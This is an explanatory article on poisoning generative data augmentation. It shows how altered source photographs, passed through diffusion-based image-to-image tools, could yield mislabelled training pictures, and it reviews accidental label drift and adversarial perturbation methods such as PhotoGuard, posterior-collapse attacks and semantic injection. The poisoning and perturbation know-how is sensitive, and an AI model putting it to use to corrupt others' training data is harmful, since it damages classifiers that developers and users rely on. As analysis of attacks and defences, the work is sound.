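# Poisoning generative data augmentation through manipulated source images

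## How image-to-image augmentation assigns labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". Developers build one from a labelled training set of pairs (x, y), where x is a picture and y is its label, the name of what it shows. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, over many passes, until its answers mostly agree with the labels, which are the only standard for whether an answer is right.

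Data augmentation means making extra training images from the ones already in the dataset. In image-to-image augmentation, a generative model redraws existing images (the source images), and each new image receives the label of its source.

This allows source-image poisoning, in which an attacker alters source images so that the images generated from them get the wrong labels. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a dog so that the generator draws a cat. The picture of a cat would then enter the training set under the label "dog", even though the attacker never changed a label. Researchers have tested several steps of this attack separately, but no published experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence, from altered photograph to damaged classifier. Concern about the attack therefore rests on evidence about the individual steps.

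### Why people generate training pictures

Many projects have very few pictures to train on. For example, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, worked on recognising leafy spurge, an invasive weed, in drone photographs taken from directly above. Somebody mapping this weed cannot simply download more examples. When the researchers searched web-scale image data for similar pictures, they got close-ups of related plants, and leafy spurge itself first appeared in 35th place, also in close-up.

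The older remedy is to flip, rotate, blur or sharpen the pictures one has. Shivashankar and Miller, in *Semantic Data Augmentation with Generative Models*, describe these as operations that leave the class label unchanged, which is right: a mirrored dog is a dog. But a mirrored dog is also the same dog on the same lawn. A generator can supply a different coat and a different lawn. On 5% of CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, they report 49.8% accuracy without augmentation, 64.1% with the classical operations and 77.5% with their generative method. On the full set the last two figures are 95.2% and 96.7%, so nearly all of the benefit sits where data is scarce. (Some of their comparison figures come from earlier papers, so the gaps are approximate.)

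*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison, with the leading designs rebuilt in a single codebase. With 25 photographs per class from Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, the classifier reached about 50% accuracy without augmentation and between 63% and 76% with generated pictures, depending on the design. But on a collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four designs tested made the classifier worse. Real photographs are also far more useful than generated ones. In another Caltech-101 test, a fifth of the real training data plus twenty generated pictures per photograph gave 49.6% accuracy, while the whole real set without augmentation gave 54.3%.

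### One dog photograph, step by step

Most recent tools would pass a 512×512-pixel photograph of a dog, labeled "dog", through some version of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the architecture, which works on a compressed version of the image because processing full-size pixels takes too much computing time.

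First, an encoder network compresses the photograph into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of the settings Rombach and colleagues tested, the grid measures 64 by 64. The grid keeps the layout and content of the scene but drops fine detail that people barely notice. The later stages change the dog by changing this grid.

Second, the tool adds random noise. If z₀ is the clean latent and ε is a grid of random numbers, the noisy latent after t steps is

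zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. Early on, the grid is mostly dog. Late in the process it is mostly static.

The third step is denoising. A network trained to predict the noise in a latent makes its prediction, the tool removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats. The text prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", enters at every cycle through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and each location in the image grid takes in a weighted mixture of them, with the heaviest weights on the vectors that match it best. The prompt can therefore influence what appears in a particular part of the picture. The mixture is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q comes from the image grid, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the dimension of the vectors in Q and K.

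Fourth, a decoder network turns the cleaned latent back into pixels in a single pass. The new picture resembles the original to some degree and ideally still shows a dog. Because the noise is random, running the same photograph through again gives a different picture.

How closely the output resembles the source depends mainly on noise strength, which sets how much of the source the tool destroys before it starts redrawing. The idea comes from *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), which turned crude colour strokes into realistic images by starting the denoising from a partly noised copy of the user's input instead of from pure noise. At strength 0 the output is the input itself, and at strength 1 it is a random sample unrelated to the input. Between the two, Meng, He and colleagues measured that adding noise made the pictures steadily more realistic but less faithful to the input. Noise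 strength is an ordinary user setting, which Hugging Face's *Text-guided image-to-image generation*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes as a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

Meng and colleagues found that strengths of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for their stroke paintings, but people who augment training sets often use much higher values. Li and colleagues used 25 denoising steps in most of their tests, so a strength of 0.9 redraws the image over about 22 steps and a strength of 0.1 over two or three. In their tests of Real Guidance, one of the earliest designs, accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 55.0% at strength 0.1 to 65.4% at 0.9, and two other sets of common objects showed the same pattern. For bird species, however, 0.1 was the safe choice because the generator could not redraw them accurately without extra training.

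The source image and the prompt together determine what a generated picture shows, and noise strength sets how much each contributes. At a strength of 0.9, most of what makes the picture a dog comes from the prompt, while at 0.1 nearly all of it comes from the photograph. An attacker who can alter only the photograph is working against a prompt that names the true class, and at high strength the noise also wipes out most of the photograph. At low strength more of the alteration gets through, but the generator redraws so little that turning a dog into something else should be harder. It is not obvious from the mechanism alone which setting favours the attacker.

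### The inheritance rule

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, write the labelling rule out formally. Let G be the augmentation tool, and let m be the expansion ratio, the number of generated pictures per source image. From a source pair (x, y) the tool draws m pictures and stores each of them with y:

(x, y) → (G₁(x), y), (G₂(x), y), …, (Gₘ(x), y)

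The subscripts mark separate random draws. Each y on the right is the inherited label, copied from the y on the left regardless of what G generates. If the third picture shows a cat, the tool still labels it "dog".

Li and colleagues note that most methods copy the source image's label to the generated image, "assuming label preservation during synthesis". Older operations such as mirroring satisfy this assumption by construction, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. Whether a generator preserves the label is an empirical question, and generators sometimes fail to do so by accident, even without an attacker.

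Some pipelines add a check. GIF, one of the designs in the benchmark, steers generation towards pictures that keep their class. It does this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Li and colleagues also found that simple filtering rules helped in some settings. These checks are optional additions to the rule, though. A pipeline works without them and often still improves the classifier's accuracy, so developers have little reason to notice that they are missing.

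Developers also differ in how they feed the generated pictures to the classifier. The simplest way is to add them all to the real ones. Li and colleagues generated five pictures per real one (m = 5) in their main tests, so under this scheme five of every six training pictures were generated. Trabucco and colleagues instead fill each place in a training batch with either a real photograph or one of its generated versions, with equal probability. A third scheme replaces real pictures with generated ones from a common pool. Li and colleagues consider it convenient that this scheme needs no record of which generated picture came from which source, but without that record it is harder to trace a bad picture to its source.

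### The main designs

The dog example above follows the most common design, which adds noise to the source image and then redraws it under a prompt that names the class. Real Guidance names the class in a stock phrase. DA-Fusion, which Trabucco and colleagues built, can't rely on class names, because the generator could not draw leafy spurge from its name. Instead, it learns a new token for each class from a few labelled photographs and puts that token in the prompt. It also picks the noise strength at random from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so some of its pictures stay close to the source and others keep almost nothing of it.

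*Cap2Aug* (2022) prompts the generator with a caption of the image instead of the class name, because a class name would let the generator draw on everything it learned from its own huge training set, which defeats the point of a test with few images. The security drawback is that the prompt no longer states the label independently of the image. If an altered photograph also misled the captioning, the prompt and the photograph would steer the generator in the same wrong direction.

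Prompted editing works from an instruction instead of a description. InstructPix2Pix is a version of Stable Diffusion trained on paired images and written instructions to make the changes a user asks for. In *DiffuseMix*, Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024) use it with a short list of filter-like prompts: autumn, snowy, sunset, watercolour art. They chose these because they change the look of the whole picture without disturbing its structure. None of the prompts mentions a dog, so if the output shows a dog, it must come from the source image.

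Islam and colleagues then combine half of the edited picture with the other half of the source image, and blend in a fractal pattern at 20% weight. The final image is therefore 40% original, 40% generated and 20% fractal by weight. Even if the generator's output is very poor, half of the real dog photo remains under the pattern, along with half of any changes an attacker made to its pixels.

*Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) goes further and keeps the whole subject. Its tool cuts the animal out of the photograph with a segmentation model, generates a new background from a written caption, and pastes the animal back, perhaps flipped or resized. Because the generator never redraws the animal, source-image poisoning in the sense above would have very little opportunity to work unless the segmentation failed.

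Diff-Mix, a successful method, combines a source image from one class with a prompt from another, so the output keeps the source's background but shows an object from the second class. The usual practice of giving the output its source's label would be wrong here. Li and colleagues note that some methods assign modified labels, much like older techniques that blend two images and their labels.

All of these differ from text-to-image generation, which starts from pure noise and a prompt instead of a source image and takes its label from the class the developer requested. Someone who plants altered photographs can therefore affect text-to-image generation only by reaching the generator's training data. Image-to-image generation, which does take in outside photographs, is the mainstream choice for augmentation according to Li and colleagues, because pictures generated from scratch often fit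 poorly with the real data.

### Poisons, backdoors and the assumed attacker

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. A dirty-label poison is a training example whose label does not match the picture, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct, and the harmful change is in the pixels. In one example, which Xiang and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier attacks, the attacker lays a regular striped pattern over some pictures of the target class, such as dogs, and leaves their labels unchanged.

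Those stripes are used to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. In the classic case, the attacker adds a small fixed patch to pictures of various things and relabels them all "dog", and someone else trains a classifier on them. The classifier then behaves normally except when the patch is present, when it answers "dog". Xiang and colleagues use "dirty-label" and "clean-label" for two kinds of backdoor attack, but a poison doesn't need a trigger. Any damage the misfiled cat does comes only from its being in the wrong folder.

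The attacker here can only place images where a dataset builder will collect them, for instance on a photo-sharing site. The builder decides on the labels, chooses and runs the generator, and trains the classifier. The attacker can reasonably expect a picture that looks like a dog to be labeled "dog", but cannot ensure this. Xiang and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who works inside the generation step, adding a trigger to the latents and choosing what fraction of the target class will carry it.

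An outsider who doesn't control an augmentation pipeline may still be able to guess which model it uses. Li and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 for their benchmark partly because most recent studies use it, and an outsider could guess that model for the same reason. The prompt, the noise strength and the random noise are harder to guess.

The assumption that the attacker cannot influence the generator does not fully hold either. DA-Fusion learns its class tokens from the same labelled photographs that it later redraws, and Diff-Mix also adjusts part of the image network on them. A planted photograph would therefore influence the generator slightly before being redrawn. With only a handful of photographs per class, one of them could be a sizeable share of what the generator learns from.

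The attacker wants an altered photograph x′ that meets two conditions. People must still see y in x′, so that it gets the label y, and G(x′) must show something other than y, either anything else or a class the attacker has chosen. If both hold, the stored pair (G(x′), y) is a dirty-label poison made by the builder's own tool. Someone checking the collected photographs by eye would find nothing wrong with them or their labels, because the mistake is visible only in the generated pictures.

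## When augmentation changes the class by accident

Augmentation preserves a label if a competent judge, shown only the generated image and the list of classes, would still pick the source image's label. Label drift occurs when a generated image accidentally fails this test.

Whether a generated picture still matches its label depends on which classes the classifier distinguishes. If a generator redraws a beagle as a basset hound, the label "dog" is still correct for a classifier that sorts dogs from cats and trucks, and the new animal adds useful variety. But the picture is now mislabeled for a classifier that sorts breeds. Rahat and colleagues show a real case in which image-to-image augmentation turned a prairie chicken into what looked like a parrot, and text-to-image generation left out the red neck ring that identifies the bird. The label "bird" would still have been correct in both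 cases.

Accidental class changes are harder to detect in medical scans, where the label can depend on one small patch. If the generator smooths away the tumour in a scan labelled "tumour", the new scan can match its source almost everywhere, with the same organ and believable tissue, but the label will be wrong. Overall resemblance to the source is therefore poor evidence that the label is still correct.

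Augmentation can also change which object is most prominent in a picture that contains two. A photograph of a dog beside a cat, labelled "dog", might come back with a large cat in front and a blurred dog behind. If each picture can have only one label, neither label is clearly right for the new picture, and "dog" was already one of two correct labels for the source. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators a middle option, "partly class", for doubtful cases in *CNS-Bench*, a set of generated pictures for testing classifiers. One example is an insect with the shape and size of a ladybug but no black dots.

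### Finer classes are easier to lose

Li and colleagues also tried coarser labels on the 810-species collection, where every design had made the classifier worse. They sorted the same 9,721 photographs into 339 families and then into 123 orders. Accuracy fell by three to nine points with species labels and by three or four with family labels. The best design improved accuracy only with order labels, from 55.0% to 55.4%. These gains were mainly in groups such as insects and fungi that stand out from their background, while some plant groups lost accuracy.

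These figures measure accuracy, which can fall for reasons other than wrong labels. But Li and colleagues did see inaccurate details in the generated species, and some images did not show the intended concept at all.

Their blood-cell test is the most similar to the tumour case. The eight cell types differ in small features such as the shape of the nucleus and the staining around it. After fine-tuning on a few real images, the generator produced cells that looked right overall but got these features wrong. With 25 real images per type, accuracy was 77.7% without augmentation. Real Guidance, which used no fine-tuning and a noise strength of 0.3, raised it to 86.7%. Diff-Mix, at strength 0.7, lowered it to 70.4%, with wide variation between runs. The two designs differ in more than noise strength, so the gap can't be attributed to noise strength alone, but Li and colleagues credit the low strength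 with keeping the labels consistent.

### Why more noise brings both variety and drift

The noising formula from the previous section, in which aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise is added, explains why fine distinctions disappear first. Take the clean latents of a beagle and a basset hound in the same pose, a distance D apart. Noising shrinks the gap between them to √aₜ · D, while the noise has a spread of √(1 − aₜ) in every direction. How well anything could still tell the two apart depends on the ratio

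D · √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ))

At aₜ = 0.9 the multiplier on D is 3, and at aₜ = 0.1 it is one third. Two dog breeds have a small D, so they become indistinguishable at a noise level where a dog and a truck are still easy to tell apart.

When a noisy latent fits several different originals, denoising can lead to any of them. This gives the developer variety, but it can also change the class if the originals include other animals as well as dogs. More noise widens the range of originals that fit, so it increases both variety and class changes unless something other than the source image, usually the prompt, keeps the class fixed.

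*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to each training photograph, applies a single denoising step without a prompt, and keeps the original label. At high noise, some versions of a dog photograph resembled buildings.

Surprisingly, this did little harm. The accuracy of a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 76.2% to 76.0% on ordinary test pictures and rose from 17.9% to 20.9% on heavily corrupted ones.

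Their explanation is based on image quality. A single denoising step produces roughly an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average is sharp when there is little noise, because the candidates look alike, and becomes blurrier as noise increases and the candidates differ more. The images most likely to have lost their class are therefore also the worst-looking, and the classifier can learn to be less confident whenever an image looks bad.

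A sharp picture of the wrong class gives no such warning. Training penalises the classifier by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the stored label. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 for a sharp picture of a cat labelled "dog", the penalty is 4.6, compared with about 0.05 for a correct label that it gave 0.95. The easiest way to avoid such penalties is to become less confident about everything, including real photographs. Sastry and colleagues avoided multi-step denoising because it would improve the pictures without making their labels more reliable. Ordinary augmentation tools use many denoising steps, so their mislabelled pictures tend to be sharp.

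The accuracy figures support only the half of the argument about smeared pictures. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for the other half. They repeated a bird-species test with newer versions of Stable Diffusion. With five photographs per species, the classifier reached 52.2% accuracy without augmentation. Adding pictures from version 1.5 raised this to 60.4%, but pictures from version 2.1 lowered it to 48.7% and version 3.5 to 44.7%. The newer pictures looked better but had lost details such as feather colour and beak shape. On everyday objects, all three versions did about equally well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the newer generators with the same recipe as the old one, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a developer who switches to a newer generator because its pictures look better could end up with more wrong labels.

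### Changing the class on purpose

*GeNIe* (Koohpayegani, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same effect deliberately and for a benign purpose. Like Diff-Mix, it redraws a source image using a prompt for another class. It then labels the new image with the prompt's class. The features left over from the source make the new image a usefully difficult training example. Because the new image doesn't inherit the source's label, it is mislabelled only if its class fails to change.

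They measured how often that happened on mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate the pictures and a separate ImageNet classifier to label them. At noise strength 0.5, the classifier assigned 73.4% of the pictures to the prompt's class. The share rose to 85.8% at 0.6, 94.5% at 0.7, 98.2% at 0.8 and 99.3% at 0.9.

For most source images, the class has already flipped by a strength of 0.5. The change is abrupt, but the strength at which it happens varies. In one example from Koohpayegani and colleagues, the jump falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and in another between 0.2 and 0.4. They suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the generator has trouble producing pictures halfway between two classes because such pictures are so unlike natural images. Their adaptive version tries several strengths for each source and picks the one just after the largest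 jump, which put 98.9% of pictures in the intended class.

The failures lowered accuracy. With five real photographs per class, the generated pictures gave 87.2% accuracy at strength 0.8 but only 77.6% at 0.5, where roughly a quarter of them missed their class. That was worse than using no generated pictures, since simple cropping and flipping had given 83.4%.

Noise only removes what the source image contributes to the class, and the prompt then supplies what is missing. This is why more noise made the labels more reliable in these results, even though it can cause drift in other cases. In ordinary augmentation the prompt names the true class, so high strength is fairly safe if the generator can draw that class well. This fits the good results that Li and colleagues got at a strength of 0.9 on everyday objects. For bird species that the generator could not draw from their names, high strength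 gave them distorted pictures, irrelevant ones, and convincing birds of the wrong species.

### Keeping part of the source

Islam and colleagues designed DiffuseMix more cautiously, using filter-like edits and keeping half of the original photograph to protect the label. In 2024 they reported gains over training without it of 6.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, 8.5 on Tiny-ImageNet and about 3 on ImageNet. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, which used far fewer real photographs, DiffuseMix beat no augmentation on CIFAR-100 by 58.6% to 55.2%, but the other five generative designs reached between 66.7% and 71.4%. DiffuseMix was narrowly ahead on aircraft models with a single photograph per class, where there was too little data to teach the generator what each aircraft looks like.

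Neither team counted how many augmented pictures still matched their labels, but one test by Li and colleagues offers indirect evidence. They trained on augmented pictures alone, using five source photographs for each bird species. DiffuseMix did slightly better without the real photographs (55.9%) than with them (53.7%), while Diff-II, which redraws the whole picture, fell from 60.9% to 41.1%. Preserving half the source picture seems to keep the label correct but reduce the variety that makes augmentation worthwhile on easy classes.

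### How often drift happens

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run real photographs through an ordinary image-to-image tool and had people count how many changed class. The closest measurements come from related tasks.

Dünkel and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, discarded about a quarter of them for failing automatic checks, and then produced versions of the rest with more and more snow or a stronger cartoon style. This gave 2,966 pictures at each edit strength. Automatic classifiers passed the easy cases, and two people judged each of the hard ones. At the weakest edit, 0.4% of the pictures were no longer clearly in their class. The share rose to 2%, 8%, 16% and 29% as the edit grew stronger, which left 2,110 pictures in class at the strongest edit.

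These rates don't transfer directly to augmentation. The starting pictures were generated, the edit strength is a different setting from noise strength, and the lost share may include borderline cases such as the ladybug without dots. Dünkel and colleagues also wanted strong edits because they were building a difficult test. Even so, turning up one setting on one generator raised the lost share from almost nothing to more than a quarter.

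In *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025), three outside annotators checked whether animal pictures showed the features that mark their class. They found the features in 84.0% of text-to-image pictures and 92.5% of real photographs. Since some real photographs also failed, a generated picture can fail for reasons unrelated to generation, such as an animal facing the wrong way. Only the 8.5-point gap would be due to the generator. A missing feature is also a less serious fault than a wrong class, so the rate of true label drift could be even lower.

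*Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) compares redrawing the whole image with methods that treat the object and its background separately. It reports that whole-image redrawing "often alters class-relevant regions" but doesn't give a rate. Pasting the original object onto a new background preserved the class better but looked unnatural, so the paper proposes a method that blends the object and background more smoothly.

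*Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) avoids this problem for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The method restores the original pixels in selected regions, labels only those pixels, and excludes all generated pixels from the training loss. If the generator turns a patch of road into grass, the patch has no label that could be wrong. A classifier that assigns one label to a whole image can't use this method.

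Deliberate corruption is harder to notice without a reliable rate for accidental drift. Suppose a developer generates five pictures from each of 1,000 source images, and 5% of the pictures drift by accident, giving 250 wrong labels. An attacker who alters ten of the sources, and succeeds with every picture made from them, adds about 50. If the developer knew the accidental rate was exactly 5%, and each picture drifted independently, the extra 50 would stand out, since chance alone would typically move the count by only about 15. But pictures from the same source probably drift together, because the point at which the class flips depends on the source, so the count varies more. The developer is also unlikely to know the rate that precisely. The attack would raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 6%, whereas in the measurements by Dünkel and colleagues a single step up in edit strength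 raised the drift rate from 2% to 8%.

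## How a perturbed source image changes the generated picture

An attacker who poisons source images would have to deliberately cause the error that label drift causes by accident. Most of what researchers know about this comes from work on protecting photographs from AI editing, in which they add faint perturbations to a photograph so that an AI editor produces a bad result from it. Their tests measure how much a perturbation can change the generated picture, which is the first step of the attack, but not what a classifier would learn from that picture.

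### Why a faint change can have a large effect

A 512×512 colour photograph is a list of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Protection studies commonly allow every number to change by up to 16. Random changes of that size look like grain and have little effect on the generator, but the effect is much larger when someone chooses whether to raise or lower each number.

Take a single number in the latent, and suppose that k pixel values influence it with equal strength g, some pushing it up and others down. If random noise changes each pixel value by up to ε, most of the pushes cancel, and the latent number typically moves by about

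ε · g · √(k/3)

If someone instead picks the sign of every change so that all the pushes agree, the latent number moves by

ε · g · k

which is √(3k) times as far. With k = 10,000 that is about 170 times as far, for a similar amount of grain. Real encoders are not linear, and a useful perturbation has to steer thousands of latent numbers at once, so nobody should take the 170 literally. It does show why many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

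Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so anyone can compute how each pixel value affects the latent. A picture that any person would call a dog can enter the denoising stage with a latent close to that of another picture, and the later stages work only from the latent.

### PhotoGuard's two versions

Researchers write the search for a perturbation δ as an optimisation problem. With G as the generator and x as the photograph, the general form is

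minimise d(G(x + δ), target), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here d measures how different two pictures are, and ε is the most that any one pixel value can change. The target could be a plain grey square or a photograph of a tiger. A poisoner would use any convincing picture of a class other than y. The limit ε is a crude proxy for the requirement that people still see y in the altered photograph. For example, badly overexposing a photograph of a dog changes pixel values by far more than ε, but people would still label it "dog".

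Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, the best-known protection method, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. They tested both of its versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The encoder version ignores most of the generator. It looks for a perturbation that brings the photograph's latent close to a chosen latent, such as that of a grey image:

minimise ‖Enc(x + δ) − z_target‖², with the same cap on δ

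The diffusion version covers the whole process, prompt included, and compares the finished picture with a target picture:

minimise ‖G(x + δ) − x_target‖², again with the same cap

This takes much more computation and memory, because the search has to trace the influence of each pixel value through every denoising step. Tracing all the steps exceeded the memory of a 40 GB graphics card, so Salman and colleagues traced only a few.

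Their main example is a photograph of two men watching tennis, which an editor turns into a wedding picture with the prompt "two men in a wedding". After the encoder version, the generator still drew two men in wedding suits, although with visible flaws. The perturbation had spoiled what the latent said about the photograph, but the prompt still entered at every denoising cycle through cross-attention. After the diffusion version, no wedding suits appeared at all. (The edit left the men's heads untouched in every case, so the prompt doesn't deserve all the credit for the two men.)

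PhotoGuard was also tested on 60 edits, by comparing each edit of a perturbed photograph with the same edit of the original. One measure was SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. Random noise of the same strength, the control, gave 0.75. PhotoGuard's encoder version gave 0.58 and its diffusion version 0.50, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 in each case. The gap between the control and the two PhotoGuard versions is the effect of choosing the direction of the perturbation instead of leaving it random.

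The wedding suits are the most informative result for augmentation. If a perturbation removes the dog from the latent and the prompt is "a photo of a dog", the generator will probably draw another dog. The new picture would have little in common with its source, but the inherited label would still be right. To make the label wrong, an attacker therefore has to remove the dog, put something else in its place, and overcome the effect of the prompt. The encoder attack with a grey target only removes the dog.

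The test closest to ordinary augmentation used a picture of a white cow on a beach and the prompt "black cow on the beach". Without a perturbation, the generator produced a realistic black cow in a similar scene. With the encoder version of the perturbation, it failed to produce a realistic picture. That failure is enough for someone who wants to stop an edit, but an unrealistic picture isn't much use for planting a wrong label.

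### Ruined pictures

A perturbation can ruin the generated picture, change an attribute of what it shows, or turn it into a convincing picture of another class. Only the last makes a plausible mislabelled example.

A grey smear stored under "dog" has a bad label, since nobody who saw it would pick "dog" from the list. But it is easy to spot by eye or with a simple quality filter, and classifiers may tolerate such pictures fairly well, judging by the DiffAug experiments. A ruined picture probably just wastes a training example in most cases.

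Most protection methods aim for ruin. One of the more thorough was developed by a team that exploited a known failure of image encoders: Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*. For each number in the latent, the encoder of Stable Diffusion produces a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single value. Encoders of this type sometimes go wrong during training and give the same bell curve whatever the input, so that the latent carries no information about the picture. Specialists call this posterior collapse. Guo and colleagues cause it in a finished encoder by choosing δ to minimise

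D_KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, v) )

where μ and σ² are what the encoder produces for x + δ, v is a fixed variance, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The right-hand distribution is the same for every photograph.

The method needs only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters. Guo and colleagues note that the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. A perturbation aimed at a shared encoder could work on several generators, so an attacker can be much less certain which one the builder uses. Guo and colleagues tested perturbations made with the 1.5 encoder on version 2.0 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each. Their method disrupted the output more than four rival methods did on all five of their measures.

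Their main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five prompts: an empty one, an automatic caption of the photograph, and requests for snow, sunset lighting and a watercolour look. The last three are very similar to the filter-like prompts in DiffuseMix. On LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, their method scored 0.60 to 0.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the prompt, against 0.55 to 0.58 for PhotoGuard. With the empty prompt, the structure of the source image disappeared completely.

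Using the caption instead of the empty prompt lowered FID, which compares two whole sets of pictures, from 135 to 69 (lower means more alike). LPIPS, which compares pictures one by one, hardly changed (0.617 to 0.599). The caption may have brought back the right kind of subject but not the particular photograph. If so, many of those pictures would still have fitted their labels, but neither score measures that, so this is a guess.

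*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) targets inpainting, where the user marks a region to keep and the generator redraws the rest. Ordinary diffusion models form only rough outlines in their first denoising steps, but the paper reports that inpainting models produce fine detail, such as a face, in the very first step, probably because their training rewards them for copying the kept region. The method therefore attacks only that step, with a perturbation that makes the network's first noise prediction as large as possible. Unlike the general form above, it has no target picture, so it cannot control what appears instead.

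The tests used 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits, with five masks and ten prompts each, for 2,100 edits. CLIP scores measured how well the edits matched their prompts. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 30.2, compared with 27.9 with PhotoGuard and 26.6 with DiffusionGuard. With masks that neither method had seen while making its perturbation, the scores were 30.7 for unprotected pictures, 30.3 with PhotoGuard and 29.1 with DiffusionGuard. Most of the DiffusionGuard examples contained almost nothing recognisable, but in one the generator replaced the original dog with a different dog, so the label "dog" would still be correct.

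### Changed attributes

In *FoolSDEdit*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used faces to test whether a perturbation can change what a picture shows without spoiling it. They gave SDEdit crude stroke paintings of men and women, with no text prompt, and generated 100 faces from each. They then used CLIP to sort the faces by gender, age and race, with two categories for each attribute.

Without any attack, one painting of a woman led to male faces in 10% of cases, and the average across a set of paintings of women was 17.4%. The attack therefore only had to make an already likely error more common. Similarly, someone poisoning data augmentation would try to raise the chance of drift for a particular photograph.

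The usual faint noise, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, mostly failed. It raised the share of faces with the target gender by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method and the set of faces. Zhou and colleagues had more success with changes in exposure and motion blur, tuned to each painting. For gender, these raised the share of faces with the target attribute by 14 points on one set of faces and 20 on another. The increase was about 18 points for age and 16.5 for race. In their showcase example, the share of male faces rose from 10% to about 80%, far more than the average increase. CLIP still assigned the original attribute to between 83% and 96% of the altered paintings.

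The failure of faint noise is surprising given PhotoGuard's results. A likely reason is that SDEdit, as Zhou and colleagues used it, adds its noise directly to the pixels, where it overwhelms a faint perturbation. Stable Diffusion first passes the pixels through an encoder, which can amplify the perturbation before the model adds noise. Confirming this would require comparing the two kinds of generator directly. If this explanation is right, generators without a compressing encoder would be harder to poison with invisible changes, though perhaps not with visible ones like blur.

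Visible changes aren't necessarily a problem for an attacker, because collectors often see slightly blurred or overexposed photographs. Zhou and colleagues' results don't fully carry over to photographs. A stroke painting has so little detail that the generator must fill in most of the face, whereas a photograph constrains the output more, at least at low noise strength.

Whether a changed attribute makes the label wrong depends on the list of classes. A male face generated from a painting of a woman is still correctly labeled for a classifier that detects faces, but for one that sorts faces by gender, it is a convincing image with the wrong label.

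### Convincing pictures of another class

Guo and colleagues mention several older attacks on autoencoders, which are encoder-decoder pairs that compress and rebuild images. These attacks tried to make the decoder rebuild an image as one from a different class, but they didn't have to survive added noise, many denoising steps and a prompt.

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a protection method that is closer to what a poisoner would need. It uses a single perturbation that works on any photograph and pushes the generator to treat the photograph as a picture of something specific, such as a tiger or the footballer Ronaldo, instead of pushing the latent towards grey.

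They computed the perturbation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10,000 captioned pictures, using two goals. The injection goal is meant to plant the new subject. When the prompt names a tiger, the perturbed photograph should produce nearly the same cross-attention output as a real picture of a tiger. The suppression goal is meant to weaken the old subject. Under the photograph's own caption, the perturbed version should produce a very different output from the original. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 out of 255.

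The best evidence for a change of class is in the example pictures. The generator turned a perturbed photograph of a bus into an unrelated human figure. With an empty prompt, it turned pictures perturbed by the paper's method into something like the target, while PhotoGuard and the other methods mostly produced distortions. The comparison with an empty prompt is a little unfair to the generator, though, because it often failed to rebuild the source image even without a perturbation, and in one case it turned a bus into something else.

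The effect was weaker with ordinary prompts. Outputs from perturbed pictures of a man, a cow and a deer matched their prompts, but differed a lot from the source images and often looked unnatural. When the prompt was compatible with the target, the output blended the two. For example, a prompt for a person combined with the Ronaldo perturbation tended to produce a middle-aged man with tanned skin, which would be a change of attribute rather than class.

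For their main figures, Lee and colleagues generated 500 pictures in ten classes and edited each with and without the perturbation at a noise strength of 0.8. They then used CLIP features to measure how similar each result was to its source, with 1 meaning identical. The tiger perturbation lowered the average similarity from 0.744 to 0.673. Four other targets gave averages between 0.673 and 0.681, so the choice of target made little difference to this score.

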